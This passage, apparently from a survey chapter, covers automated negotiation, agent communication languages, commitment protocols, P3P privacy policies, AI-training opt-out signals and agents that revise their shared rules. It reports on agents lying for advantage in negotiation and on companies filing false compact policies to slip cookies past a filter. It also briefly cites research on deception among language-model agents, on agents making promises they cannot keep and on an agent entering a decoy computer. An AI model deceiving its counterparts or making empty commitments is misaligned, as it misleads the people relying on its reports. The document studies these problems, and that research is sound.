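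Oddly, the agents are more honest when they have fewer kinds of lottery to choose from. *The case of the lying postman*, another paper by the same pair, reports that an agent can gain by hiding letters when any kind of lottery is allowed. Suppose each agent has letters for five houses, all 1 km from the office on separate roads, and four of the houses are on both lists. Honest agents save 4 km each. If A hides its letter for one of the shared houses, the agents may agree on a lottery that gives A a 3/4 chance of visiting only two houses, including the one it concealed. On that route A can deliver the hidden letter without travelling farther, and it saves 4.5 km on average. In an all-or-nothing lottery, the same lie would save it only 3.83 km. Designers who want honest declarations therefore have a reason to forbid some deals that look efficient.

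### When the goals conflict

Postmen never get in each other's way, but the agents Zlotkin and Rosenschein study in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* can, because their actions have side effects. One agent may achieve another's goal by accident, or make it impossible. A goal in a *state-oriented domain* is a set of acceptable end states, such as every arrangement of blocks in which the white one is on top of the black one.

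Sometimes both goals are achievable, but only with more work than either agent would need alone. In one example, each agent could reach its own goal in 2 moves, while satisfying both goals takes 8 moves, with one agent making 6 and the other 2. If utility is measured against working alone, no deal is acceptable. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore measure it from the *worth* of the goal, the most moves an agent would make to achieve it. If A's goal is worth 3 moves and B's is worth 6, the agents gain 1 move's worth of benefit between them. They share it equally if A takes the 2-move role with probability 7/8.

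B does more of the work because it honestly declared a higher worth for its goal. Both agents therefore have a reason to understate what their goals are worth, much as a buyer hides the highest price they would pay. If both understate too far, they miss a deal that would have helped them. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare two rules for the case where both declare a worth below the cost of working alone. A strict rule ends the negotiation, which discourages understatement but also blocks honest agents who could only have succeeded together. A tolerant rule lets them continue, which wastes fewer opportunities but is less stable.

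If no end state satisfies both goals, the agents can toss a coin to decide whose goal to pursue. The product rule always makes the coin fair, even if one agent would gain far more than the other. They can do better by cooperating before the toss. Suppose both want two blocks swapped but disagree about where a third should go. Each values its complete goal at 8 moves and would need 10 to achieve it alone, so neither would start. Sharing the swap takes each of them 2 moves, and the winner of a coin toss then needs 2 more to place the third block. Each can expect to gain $\tfrac{1}{2}(8-2)-2 = 1$.

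Lies are harder to prevent here than in the post office. In another blocks example, honest agents would each save 4 moves. A pretends to have a less demanding goal, one it could achieve alone in 2 moves, and so gets the lighter role. The only end state that satisfies both B's goal and A's pretended goal also satisfies A's real goal. A saves 6 moves and B saves 2. B does the hidden work without knowing it, whereas a postman who hides a letter has to deliver it itself. No choice of lottery removes A's incentive to lie.

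In all these cases an agent achieves its goal completely or not at all. *Compromise in negotiation*, also by Zlotkin and Rosenschein, instead uses a *worth function*, which gives every end state a value. In these *worth-oriented domains*, an agent can relax its goal by degrees. For example, the refrigerated van needs 30 minutes to warm up between the fish and the tomatoes. Suppose the fish seller assigns a value of 10 to returning the van at 11:00 and 8 to returning it at 10:30, while the greengrocer assigns 10 to starting at 11:00 and 7 to starting at 11:30. If each insisted on its first choice, they would have to toss a coin, with an expected value of 5 each. Returning the van at 10:30 gives the fish seller 8 and the greengrocer 10, while starting at 11:30 gives them 10 and 7. The early return has the larger product, 80 against 70.

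### How far the assumptions hold

One of the theorems' stated assumptions is that agents care only about averages, so they prefer a 51% chance of $100 to a certain $50. They therefore accept an all-or-nothing lottery, even though one agent ends up doing all the work. A small firm might refuse such a gamble. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also note that if both postmen had to wait at the office until the last letter arrived, they might prefer to divide the work and finish sooner.

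Both agents must also know the cost function, which for postmen means having the same map and being able to find the shortest round trip for any set of houses. Finding that trip is hard to compute when there are many houses, a problem the papers largely set aside. If A wrongly believed that a road was closed, its honest offers could look like lies to B.

Each negotiation stands alone, so agents have no reputation to protect, and B can catch A lying only during the negotiation. Repeated encounters might deter some of the lies in the table, because B could refuse to deal with A again, but they would also allow promises and threats about future deals, which the theorems do not cover. Deals are also binding, and someone can check whether an agent delivered the letters it accepted. The rules therefore protect the honesty of declarations but assume conformance, meaning that agents do what they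 agreed to do.

Other researchers relaxed some of these conditions. Sarit Kraus and colleagues studied agents that lose value the longer they negotiate. According to Zlotkin and Rosenschein, these agents' attitudes to time influence which deal they reach, but they can still reach it without delay. Katia Sycara dropped the assumption of fixed goals and studied how agents persuade each other to change them.

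The restriction to two agents is harder to lift, because with three or more an offer may be better for one opponent and worse for another, so it is no longer obvious what counts as a concession. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) extends a simple concession strategy to many parties. The strategy needs no model of the opponents and has no settings to tune, yet it beat the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 rounds of an international competition for negotiating programs. The original two-party version had similar successes, which its designers took as a sign that the standard test problems may be too easy. Winning a competition also doesn't show that a strategy makes honesty pay, since it can score well against existing opponents and still be exploited by a new one.

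Zeuthen's idea is still used, including on problems very different from the postmen's. *A Multi-Agent Consensus Protocol for Stable Software Remodularization* (2026) applies the smallest-concession principle to regrouping a program's modules. On a system of 113 modules, each step took an average of 1.24 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

Agents built on this theory never became a common way to write software. Wooldridge and colleagues give several reasons, including weak computers, tools that didn't fit how developers work, and the difficulty people had in telling an agent what they wanted. A human assistant knows that nobody flying from London to Delhi wants a nine-hour stopover in Moscow to save £10, but a traveller could never list every such preference for a program. Wooldridge and colleagues think language models solve much of this problem, because people can explain themselves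 in ordinary words. But an agent that infers its principal's preferences from a conversation has only an estimate of them, and rules that reward honesty can't correct a goal the agent has misunderstood.

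## Agent languages and public commitments

The postmen could negotiate because both read an offer in the same way. Programs from different developers share no such understanding unless someone supplies it. In the 1990s researchers tried to supply it with agent communication languages, which define a set of message types and what each one means. The idea came from the philosophy of speech acts, which treats speaking as a way of acting. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a football match, where the referee can make something a foul by calling "foul" but a player who shouts the same word cannot.

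### Messages defined by beliefs

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, grew out of a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began around 1990. *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) gives an example in which an agent named joe asks a stock server for the price of IBM shares. The message has a type (*ask-one*), a sender, a receiver and a label for the reply to repeat. It also names the language the query is written in and the vocabulary it assumes. The software that delivers the message does not need to read the query itself. The server replies with a *tell* message that gives the price as 14.

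For its first few years, KQML had no formal account of what *tell* meant. Labrou and colleagues present one based on the mental states of both agents. The sender must believe the content and know that the receiver wants an answer about it. When the exchange is complete, the receiver knows that the sender believes the content. Under these conditions, an agent cannot use *tell* to volunteer information, so Labrou and colleagues suggest a second message type, *proactive-tell*, for information that nobody requested.

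The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, then standardised a successor. FIPA (2002) gives 22 message types a formal definition each. The central one is *inform*. When agent $i$ informs agent $j$ that $\varphi$ is true, the definition is

$$\text{precondition: } B_i\varphi \wedge \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\varphi) \qquad \text{intended effect: } B_j\varphi$$

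Here $B_i\varphi$ means that $i$ believes $\varphi$. $\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ believes either $\varphi$ or its negation, and $\mathit{Uif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ thinks one of the two more likely without being certain. So the sender must believe what it reports and must not think that the receiver already has a view on it. Whether the receiver ends up believing $\varphi$ depends on how much it trusts the sender.

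Many of the other types build on *inform*. To *agree* to a request is to inform the other agent that one intends to carry it out, perhaps once some condition holds. If a merchant's agent agrees to deliver 50 boxes of plums after payment, it has only reported an intention. If it drops that intention the next day, it has broken no rule of the language, because the report was true when sent.

### Why outsiders cannot check compliance

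Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected in 1998 that nobody can tell whether an agent obeys such definitions. If one agent informs another that it is raining, an outsider checking the message against the standard has to find out whether the sender believed it. Reading the program seldom settles this. Most programs have no data structure labelled "beliefs", and two programs with identical belief structures may still behave differently because the rest of their code differs. The outsider is left to rely on the designer's word. When a deal goes wrong, no one can show which agent failed to comply, and Singh considered a standard useless without a test of compliance.

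The definitions also cause problems in ordinary business. At the end of a negotiation, a seller may want to record that the price is $5. It believes the buyer already knows this, so the second half of the precondition fails and the seller may not send an *inform*. The first half requires the seller to be sincere, which the buyer cannot safely assume.

In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) considers untestable meanings the fatal flaw of the first agent languages. The labour of building shared vocabularies and a poor fit with the architecture of the web also contributed to their failure.

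### A commitment and its life cycle

Singh proposed to define messages by the obligations they create in public. Someone who makes the winning bid at an auction owes the price, whatever they privately intended. *Commitments for MAS*, Singh's retrospective, separates this social commitment from the psychological kind, an agent's attachment to its own plans, which was then the standard concept in AI. A social commitment has a debtor, who owes something, and a creditor, to whom the debtor owes it. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, writes it as

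$$C(\text{debtor}, \text{creditor}, \text{condition}, \text{result})$$

The debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true.

King, Günay and colleagues (2017) use the example of a purchase with two deadlines in *Tosca*. The customer has 10 units of time after the quote to pay, and the merchant must ensure that the goods ship within 5 units of the payment. Suppose the units are days, the goods are the plums and the merchant sends its quote on 1 June.

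| State or operation | What happens | What the parties then owe |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The merchant sends the quote on 1 June | The merchant owes the plums if the customer pays by 11 June |
| Expired | The customer has not paid by 11 June | Nothing |
| Detached | The customer pays on 4 June | The merchant owes shipment by 9 June, with no further condition |
| Discharged | The plums ship on 8 June | Nothing |
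| Violated | The plums have not shipped by 9 June | The merchant has broken the commitment |
| Cancelled | The merchant backs out | Nothing if the customer has not paid; otherwise this is a violation |
| Released | The customer lets the merchant off | Nothing |
| Delegated | The merchant passes the delivery to a haulier | The haulier becomes the debtor, but the merchant remains ultimately responsible |
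| Assigned | The customer passes its claim to a café | The merchant owes the plums to the café |

Singh's rule on who remains responsible after delegation is a choice. It protects the customer because, if the haulier fails to turn up, the customer can still go to the merchant it dealt with. *Combining Practical and Dialectical Commitments* follows a sale by Cisco through a similar life cycle and also attaches a context to each commitment. Here the context is a court, which gives the parties an obvious place to escalate disputes.

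A debtor can also fulfil a commitment in pieces. *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* (Singh, 2025) gives the example of a seller who promises tea and a scone to a buyer who pays or hands over a coupon. Once the tea arrives, the commitment covers only the scone. Failing to deliver the scone violates the commitment only if the buyer has paid or handed over the coupon.

Anyone who holds the messages can now check compliance without knowing what either agent believes or seeing its code, which its owner may want to keep secret. But someone still has to confirm that what the messages report is true. In the plum purchase, a message from the haulier counts as shipment even if the lorry is empty.

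### When the two sides see different messages

Each agent works out what it owes from the messages it has sent or received, so two agents with different records can disagree. If the customer pays on 4 June but the payment message does not reach the merchant until 5 June, then for a day the customer expects a shipment that the merchant does not know it owes.

King and colleagues call two agents aligned when the creditor never expects more than the debtor knows about. If the customer, as creditor, concludes that a commitment has been created, detached or violated, the merchant, as debtor, must be able to conclude the same. If the merchant concludes that it has been discharged or expired, so must the customer. The opposite mismatch does no harm, as when a quote is still on its way and the merchant knows that it is committed but the customer expects nothing yet.

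The late payment message resolves the problem when it arrives. The problem is worse if the customer pays through an escrow service, a third party that holds the money until the goods have shipped, because the payment message then goes only to that service. The merchant may never learn of the payment, and on 10 June the customer will consider the merchant in breach.

Tosca is a method for finding such gaps and adding the messages that close them. It takes two inputs. One is the list of commitments. The other is a protocol that sets out what information each message needs and what it creates. For instance, a payment needs an order number that only a quote can create, so the customer cannot pay before receiving a quote. For the escrow purchase, the derivation goes as follows:

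1. Tosca turns each state of the commitment into a requirement. One of them is that if the customer knows it paid within 10 days of the quote, the merchant must be able to learn this.
2. It splits the requirement into single messages, here the payment and the quote.
3. It drops the quote, because the merchant sent it.
4. The merchant neither sends nor receives the payment message, so Tosca adds a new message in which the customer forwards a copy.

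Some commitments depend on others. For example, the escrow service promises to pass the money to the merchant once the merchant has discharged its commitment to the customer. The service sees the payment but not the quote or the shipment, so Tosca adds copies of both for it.

A commitment with an exception needs messages in both directions. Suppose a haulier owes a merchant a timely shipment, and the shipment does not count if the merchant reports damage within 5 days. The haulier has to tell the merchant that the goods shipped, or the merchant will think the haulier is late. If the merchant then reports damage, the report has to reach the haulier, which would otherwise think it had finished.

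King and colleagues prove that if the original protocol could always run to completion and never gave one item two contradictory values, the enlarged protocol has both properties too. They also prove that, whatever has happened so far, some further sequence of messages can bring the agents back into alignment.

The second result shows that agreement is possible, but nothing forces an agent to send the copies. If a customer forgets to forward its escrow payment message, the merchant still won't know about the payment. The proof also assumes that both agents judge deadlines alike. If the customer sends its payment message an hour before the deadline and it takes two hours to arrive, the customer will consider the payment on time but the merchant will consider the offer expired. Forwarding can't help, because both already have the message. King and colleagues recommend deadlines about ten times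 longer than the worst delay and clock error. This makes such disputes rarer, but they can still occur if a customer pays at the last minute.

Liu instead has each person's agents share a permanent ledger. Routine updates need only the sender's signature. A change in the state of a commitment, such as a revised deadline or a claim that the goods have shipped, is not settled in either ledger until the other party countersigns. This should prevent the two ledgers from ever holding contradictory settled entries, but a party can leave a matter open by refusing to sign, and people then have to resolve it.

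### Formal meanings or conversation

Language models have reopened the question of whether agents need these formal methods. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares a formal request for a price with the plain sentence "Find out how much item 66A costs!" A language model can recognise the sentence as a request. Nobody has to design a vocabulary in advance, and agents can clear up misunderstandings by discussing them. They can also coordinate in plain language, so if one agent announces that it will summarise the meeting notes, another can infer that it should leave the notes alone.

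It is less clear how reliably agents make such inferences. Bădică and colleagues report tests in which language-model agents coordinated well when a decision depended mostly on the rules of a game and its visible state. The agents did worse when they had to consider what a partner believed or intended, and an agent has to guess a partner's intentions when nobody declares them. The tests predate the models of 2026, which may well do better.

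*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which models developed structured protocols without instruction when cooperation earned a reward. Agents of rival companies may have less reason to do so, since a vague promise is easier to escape. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) notes that most research gives agents a common format or fixed roles at the start, because two models may not share a frame of reference. Success under those conditions is therefore weak evidence of how well unfamiliar agents would coordinate through conversation alone. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) tests this more directly by letting two simulated household robots talk freely and comparing their private maps of the house, to distinguish real agreement from talk that only sounds like it.

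Dignum and Dignum defend formal meanings with an example. Someone wants to avoid a visitor to their university, so their agent asks the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should give the time only if it already has it. A helpful language model might instead ask the visitor and mention who wanted to know. The older languages had separate message types for "tell me if you know" and "find out for me". A carefully worded sentence could draw the same distinction, but the person or model writing it would have to think of it.

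Other advocates argue that conversation loses information. According to *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025), the meaning of messages drifts and the agents' understandings of the situation diverge. *CBCL* (2026) relates this to the fact that many different internal states of a model can produce the same sentence, so a listener cannot recover which one did. It proposes a formal language that agents can extend by suggesting new dialects to each other, which would avoid some of the rigidity of 1990s agent languages. It also cites a finding that models solve deductive problems better with the logic language Prolog than by reasoning in words alone. That supports using formal notation for reasoning, but two agents could each use Prolog privately and still misunderstand each other.

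*G2CP* (2026) addresses the misunderstanding itself by having agents refer to numbered points in a shared graph of knowledge, so that they mean the same item. This requires a graph that all the agents accept. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that researchers have already built languages, negotiation methods and reputation systems for agents, and that developers who ignore them will have to reinvent them. But few developers adopted the earlier FIPA standards, and Bădică and colleagues fear the same will happen to newer proposals. One of these is Agora, a compromise in which language models choose a suitable protocol for each exchange.

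Liu tested how the order in which claims arrive affects a language model's answers. Over 1,908 trials, one model answered questions after another source had supplied a claim, sometimes a false one. When a false claim arrived first and the model had little means of checking it, the model adopted the claim in 54.2% of cases. This fell to 31.6% when the model had to record its own answer before seeing the claim, and to 4.2% when the claim arrived first but the model had full means of checking it. Liu treats all the results as exploratory because a check on the model's use of tools failed. The prompts for the 54.2% and 31.6% conditions also differed in length, which may account for part of the gap. The results tentatively support rules about when an agent reads another's claim and what it can verify. Such rules would work with plain English as well as with a formal language.

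A formal message can also carry the wrong content, as when an agent entered a decoy computer in one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs. A model can also make a clear promise that it cannot keep. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies replies that depend on abilities the agent lacks, as when an assistant without a timer or lasting memory promises a reminder for tomorrow. Recording the promise as a commitment with a deadline would make the failure visible to everyone, but only after the deadline had passed. To catch it sooner, the creditor would need to know what the debtor can do before relying on its promise.

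## P3P: website privacy policies that browsers could read

A privacy policy states how a website's owner promises to treat visitors' data, but it is usually too long for most visitors to finish. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) let owners publish the same promises in a form that a browser could compare with its user's preferences. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, approved P3P on 16 April 2002. W3C (2002) presented it as a cross-industry agreement that privacy advocates and data protection commissioners had helped to design. Microsoft had built P3P into Internet Explorer in the summer of 2001, which soon gave thousands of companies a practical reason to publish declarations and gave some of them a reason to publish false ones.

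### A shopper's rule and a store's policy

A P3P policy lists the data that a site collects, the purposes it uses them for, the recipients and how long it keeps them. A separate file sets each policy's scope by listing the pages it covers. Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues (2006), in *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification*, follow a shopper called Claudia to the checkout page of an online store. The store needs four pieces of information and will use them only to complete the order. Suppose that it also passes them to nobody and deletes them afterwards:

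| Part of the policy | Checkout page |
|---|---|
| Data | Name, address, card number, telephone number |
| Purpose | Completing the current order |
| Recipient | The store only |
| Retention | Until the order is complete |

Claudia's browser holds her preferences as rules. W3C drafted a language for writing them, A P3P Preference Exchange Language (APPEL), which Cover Pages (2002) describes as a basis for automated or semi-automated decisions about policies. The browser goes through the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. In words, Claudia's might be:

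1. Warn me if a site wants my telephone number and will pass it to others or use it for anything beyond the current order.
2. Accept any other policy.

The checkout policy doesn't match the first rule, so the second applies and the page opens without a prompt. If the store added telemarketing to its purposes, the first rule would match, and Claudia would see a warning and could continue or cancel the order. A stricter rule that warned her whenever a site would collect her telephone number would have matched even the original policy.

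A P3P policy lists only what a site does, and readers assume the site does nothing else. This means the owner doesn't have to list every practice the site avoids, but it also makes an empty policy look like the most protective one.

### How negotiation came and went

Only the store publishes a declaration in this example, and Claudia's rules stay on her computer. The first designers wanted the two sides to bargain. DesAutels, Lucas and Reagle (1998), in *P3P Protocol and Data Transport Working Group Draft White Paper*, worked out 13 types of message for the purpose. One of their examples runs as follows:

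1. A site proposes to give the browser an identifier, so that it can recognise the same visitor on this visit and later ones.
2. The browser refuses and proposes an identifier that works for this visit only.
3. The site accepts. The record of their agreement is a fingerprint, a short number computed from the text of the accepted proposal, which changes if anyone alters the text.

If the browser refused without a counter-proposal, the site could try another offer, perhaps with a discount for users who accepted. The exchange could go on until one side accepted or gave up, so the designers needed a way to prevent endless rounds. They postponed digital signatures to a later version because no certificate system was widely enough used. Without signatures, either party could have denied making the agreement.

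Lorrie Cranor chaired the group that wrote the specification. According to her account in *The Role of Privacy Advocates and Data Protection Authorities* (2002), the group first cut the bargaining to a single round, in which a site had to make all its offers at once and the browser picked one. A site could then no longer wait for a refusal before offering something milder. The group later dropped negotiation altogether so that site owners could publish a policy as an ordinary file, with no special software on their servers, and browser makers could build simpler tools that displayed a policy in plain terms without having to evaluate it or reach an agreement.

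Dropping negotiation probably removed little that sites would have used, since DesAutels and colleagues had already expected most sites to make "take it or leave it" offers. But if a site's policy conflicted with a user's preferences during a visit, the user now had to either accept the policy or not use the site. In October 2006 W3C held a workshop on languages for negotiating privacy policies, which Lesch lists among the P3P group's activities, but negotiation never returned to P3P.

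### The cookies that got through

Most of P3P's practical effect came through an optional extra, the compact policy. This is a string of three- and four-letter codes that a site can send along with a cookie, the small file by which it recognises a returning browser. Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 used these codes to decide which cookies to block. They were strictest with third-party cookies, which come from a company other than the site on the screen, often an advertiser. By default they treated such cookies like this:

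| What the company sends with its cookie | What the browser does |
|---|---|
| No compact policy | Rejects the cookie |
| A true statement that it collects identifying data and offers no choice | Rejects the cookie |
| A false statement that it collects nothing identifying | Accepts the cookie |
| One made-up word | Accepts the cookie |

The last row follows from how Microsoft wrote the filter. It searched for combinations of codes that signalled bad practice, but it ignored codes it did not recognise and never checked that the required ones were present.

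In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) measured how often compact policies contained errors. They started with 55,636 web addresses from the stored results of a privacy search engine, a list of sites with a privacy seal from the certifier TRUSTe, the 100 most-visited sites and 75 advertising networks. In August 2010 their program found compact policies at 33,139 of these addresses and checked each for invalid, missing or contradictory codes. It found at least one such error in 11,176 policies, or 34%. The most common error was a missing code, in 19% of all policies. Contradictions included declaring both that a site kept no data and that it kept data indefinitely.

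Six domains accounted for about 40% of the faulty policies, so the sample overstates how many separate companies made errors. Counted by domain, the error rate was 24%. TRUSTe certification made no visible difference, since 134 of the 391 certified sites with compact policies had errors, the same 34% as in the whole sample.

Some faults were slips, such as two letters swapped within a code, but others are hard to explain that way. Amazon's whole policy was the word "AMZN". Facebook's was "HONK" in 2009, and by 2010 it consisted of two codes that referred only to the handling of disputes. One string that lacked required codes appeared 2,756 times. Leon and colleagues traced it to a Microsoft support page that recommended it as a way around a cookie-blocking problem.

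Internet Explorer's default filter hardly distinguished faulty policies from the others. It would have accepted 97.6% of the faulty ones and 99.5% of those without detectable errors. A policy without detectable errors could still be false. A blog post had recommended another string because it would get cookies past any privacy setting. That string was well formed and appeared 4,360 times. The researchers checked 30 of the sites that used it. They could find no ordinary privacy policy at 15 of them, and none of the policies at the other 15 properly matched the codes. The program counted all 4,360 copies as correct, so the 34% is a minimum.

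As with the postmen who hid letters, the rules gave companies a reason to lie. Browsers blocked cookies from a company that described its tracking honestly but accepted them from one that copied a string from a blog.

### Why P3P faded

In April 2002, six of the ten most popular sites and 30% of the top 100 used P3P, according to figures from Cranor in KDnuggets' *W3C approves P3P (Platform for Privacy Preferences)* (2002). By 2010, 48 of the top 100 sent compact policies, but only 7 of them also published the full policy that the standard required. Work on the specification had stopped by then. The group released version 1.1 as a note in November 2006 because too few software makers supported it, and W3C retired it on 30 August 2018.

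One explanation is that P3P was too complicated. An earlier study that Leon and colleagues cite found syntax errors in 73% of 14,720 full policies, and conflicts between the P3P policy and the ordinary privacy policy at all 21 popular sites where it compared them. Complexity explains such errors well, but it explains the compact policies less well, because the two copied strings alone made up more than a fifth of the sample and their promoters recommended them as a way to get past the filter.

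Another explanation is that nobody checked whether declarations were true. A browser cannot see what a company does with data on its own servers, whereas drone networks can compare an aircraft's position with its declared flight plan. P3P's designers acknowledged this and left enforcement to laws and self-regulation. They had some grounds for this, because in 2002 regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was a statement consumers could rely on, which gave it the same legal standing as a written one. But as of 2010, the US Federal Trade Commission had brought no case over a machine-readable policy, though it had acted against companies over deceptive written ones.

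Defenders of P3P can also point out that written policies are no easier to verify. The format helped to expose false declarations, since a program could scan 33,139 declarations, which nobody could have done with prose policies. But companies faced no consequence for false declarations. Leon and colleagues argue that if Internet Explorer had rejected malformed policies, companies would have had a reason to correct them. They concede that harder-to-detect errors might then have become more common. Companies could have switched to a well-formed string like the blog's, so a stricter browser would also have needed the backing of a regulator. Of the three explanations, incentives best fit the evidence on compact policies, and the absence of any check allowed companies to act on those incentives.

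Some US privacy advocates doubted that easier access to policies would improve privacy, even if every policy were accurate, and feared that P3P would delay legislation. Cranor replied that supporters and critics agreed that several approaches were needed but disagreed about which deserved the most effort. Rigo Wenning, a W3C lawyer and an editor of version 1.1, told Out-Law that research on successors to P3P still built on its assumption that companies should label personal data with the promises they made about it.

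### A signal with the law behind it

With Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, the user makes the declaration instead of the website. The user's browser sends a single fixed signal with each request, which means that the user does not want their data sold or shared. Because the signal is fixed, there is no vocabulary to misuse and nothing to negotiate. The user's declaration takes priority by law in California, which requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat the signal as a valid opt-out, and in Colorado and several other states with similar rules.

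An opt-out signal is a request, so it cannot be false in the way a privacy policy can, but sites can ignore it. Investigators can partly test compliance from outside by sending the signal and checking whether a page still passes data to advertisers. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a California case that alleged, among other things, that it had ignored the signal. Another California law will require browsers to offer users such a signal from January 2027.

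### Preferences about AI training

Publishers who want to keep their work out of AI training have no such general backing. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, set up a working group in January 2025 to design a common declaration for them. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* shows that the group moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026. The first version failed the group's final review, which left members "back to square one", according to IETF's *Session Summary* (2025).

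*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft from August 2026, is far smaller than P3P. It defines two uses of content: training a generative model and search. A publisher can allow or disallow each, or state no preference. If two statements about the same content conflict, the more restrictive one applies, though a contract can override both. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) would let a publisher attach the code `train-ai=n` to a page or add it to robots.txt, the file in which site owners tell web crawlers where they may go. A revised preference would take effect only after a crawler had fetched both the new robots.txt file and the page again, and it would not apply to copies the crawler already held.

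Neither draft requires anyone to comply. Keller and Thomson leave compliance up to the recipient and any laws that apply. Their draft did not yet have the group's consensus.

On 30 October 2026 the largest AI companies moved ahead of the group. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, an individual proposal by Kelley, an Anthropic employee, uses existing robots.txt commands under a new shared name, `__usage_ai-training`. For example, a publisher could disallow training on its whole site except the press kit. According to Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?*, Anthropic began to adopt the signal at once and OpenAI promised support "in the coming months". Google aims for 2027, and Shivam's *AI training opt out* gives 1 February 2027 as Microsoft's starting date.

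The proposal was not an IETF standard in November 2026. Cooper (2026) says in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that much of the coverage left this out. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, told Digiday that the companies were using their combined influence to impose an unreviewed draft that fell well short of what publishers need.

The companies also plan to act on the signal differently. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* reports that Google will apply a refusal both to training and to the use of a site's pages to inform answers in the Gemini app, unless the site has set Google's own control separately. Microsoft will have a separate setting for answers. A newspaper that refuses training but wants chatbots to cite its articles could therefore publish one line and get different results from the two companies.

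## Agents that change their shared rules while running

An agent that revises its own declaration changes only what it seeks or promises, as when the greengrocer's agent at the depot moves its booking to 11:30. Agents can also revise the rules they all use to judge declarations. If the depot's users replace "chilled fish goes first" with "first come, first served", every booking stays as it was, but the fish seller may now have to give way.

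Designers often fix the agents' shared rules before a system starts. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) argues that if a system runs long enough, its goals or its mix of agents will change, so the rules will almost certainly need revision. The agents may then vote on new rules, or a supervising program may work them out from the agents' behaviour.

### A shared processor and its chair

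*A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) describes a voting system for agents with competing interests. In the example, the agents share a processor that only one can use at a time. Agents called subjects request it, and a chair assigns it.

The rules distinguish powers from permissions and obligations. A power determines whether an action has any effect. A subject with a request already pending has no power to make another, so the chair ignores any further request. An agent that acts without permission, or fails to meet an obligation, incurs a penalty. The chair has the power to assign the free processor to whichever subject is next, but it is not permitted to give one subject a fourth turn in a row. If it does, the subject gets the turn and the chair incurs the penalty.

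Most of these rules are fixed, but three parts can vary. The numbers in brackets are illustrative ranks, which the next step needs.

| Part of the rules | Options |
|---|---|
| Who is next | First come, first served (0); random draw (1); priority for one kind of job (2); priority for subjects without penalties (3) |
| Most turns in a row | 3 (0); 6 (1); 9 (2) |
| What the holder may run | Any job (0); only the kind it requested (1) |

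These options combine into 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 rule sets. Three of them give priority to one kind of job but let the holder run any kind, so a subject could request the favoured kind and then run something else. No agent has the power to propose those three, which leaves 21.

### How a proposal is judged

A subject proposes a new rule set, and another subject must second it. If nobody objects, the new rules take effect at once. If somebody objects, the two sides argue and the subjects without penalties vote. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt (2006) had earlier formalised a similar debate, with an option to treat silence as consent. The agents can also vote, one level higher, on how large a majority the first vote needs. The rules of that top level cannot change.

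Artikis treats the rule sets as points in a metric space, which is a set with a defined distance between any two points. If $r_i(x)$ is the rank of rule set $x$ on part $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that part, one possible distance is

$$d(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,|r_i(x) - r_i(y)|$$

Suppose that the first part has a weight of 2 and the others 1, and that the present rules are "first come, first served", "three turns" and "any job". Switching only the first part to a random draw has a distance of 2. Also switching to nine turns and only the requested kind of job raises the distance to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. With a limit of 3, agents may propose the first change but not the second. Whoever assigns the ranks and weights therefore decides which changes are small enough to propose.

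A proposal must also pass a test of expected utility, which might reflect how quickly subjects get the processor. If $U$ is the expected utility, $D$ the distance limit and $U_{\min}$ a minimum, an agent may propose a move from $x$ to $y$ when

$$d(x,y) \le D \quad\text{and}\quad \big(U(y) \ge U_{\min} \ \text{ or } \ U(y) > U(x)\big)$$

The second alternative allows a change from bad rules to slightly better ones. If the current rules fall below the minimum, agents must propose a permitted change.

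### Two votes that changed the queue

Artikis ran an example with a chair and six subjects. Subjects 1, 2, 3 and 5 requested the processor in that order, under a first come, first served rule. Subjects 3 and 5 hoped to get it sooner through a random draw, but changing the rule required a 75% majority.

1. Subject 3 proposed that future votes on the queue need only a simple majority. This passed both tests. Subject 1 objected, and the others outvoted it by 5 to 1, or 83%.
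2. Subject 5 then proposed the random draw. Suppose that the present rules had an expected utility of 70, the draw 55 and the minimum was 60. The distance of 2 was within the limit, but 55 was below both of the other figures, so subject 5 had no permission to make the proposal. It still had the power, so the proposal went ahead and subject 5 lost its vote as a penalty.
3. The remaining subjects voted 3 to 2 for the draw. That is 60%, enough under the new majority rule but not under the old one.
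4. The chair assigned the processor to subject 3, ahead of subjects 1 and 2.

Even with subject 5's vote, the result would have been 4 to 2, or 67%, so the draw could pass only because the earlier vote had lowered the required majority. Subject 2 had supported that change and then lost because of it.

The penalty did not stop the change, because subject 5's side could win without subject 5's vote. A designer could give agents the power to propose only changes that pass the utility test, so that a failing proposal would have no effect. But if the utility estimate is wrong, this strict block could shut out a useful reform. Artikis also cites general arguments against relying on strict enforcement, including that rigid systems may discourage agents from joining and that the blocking mechanism can fail.

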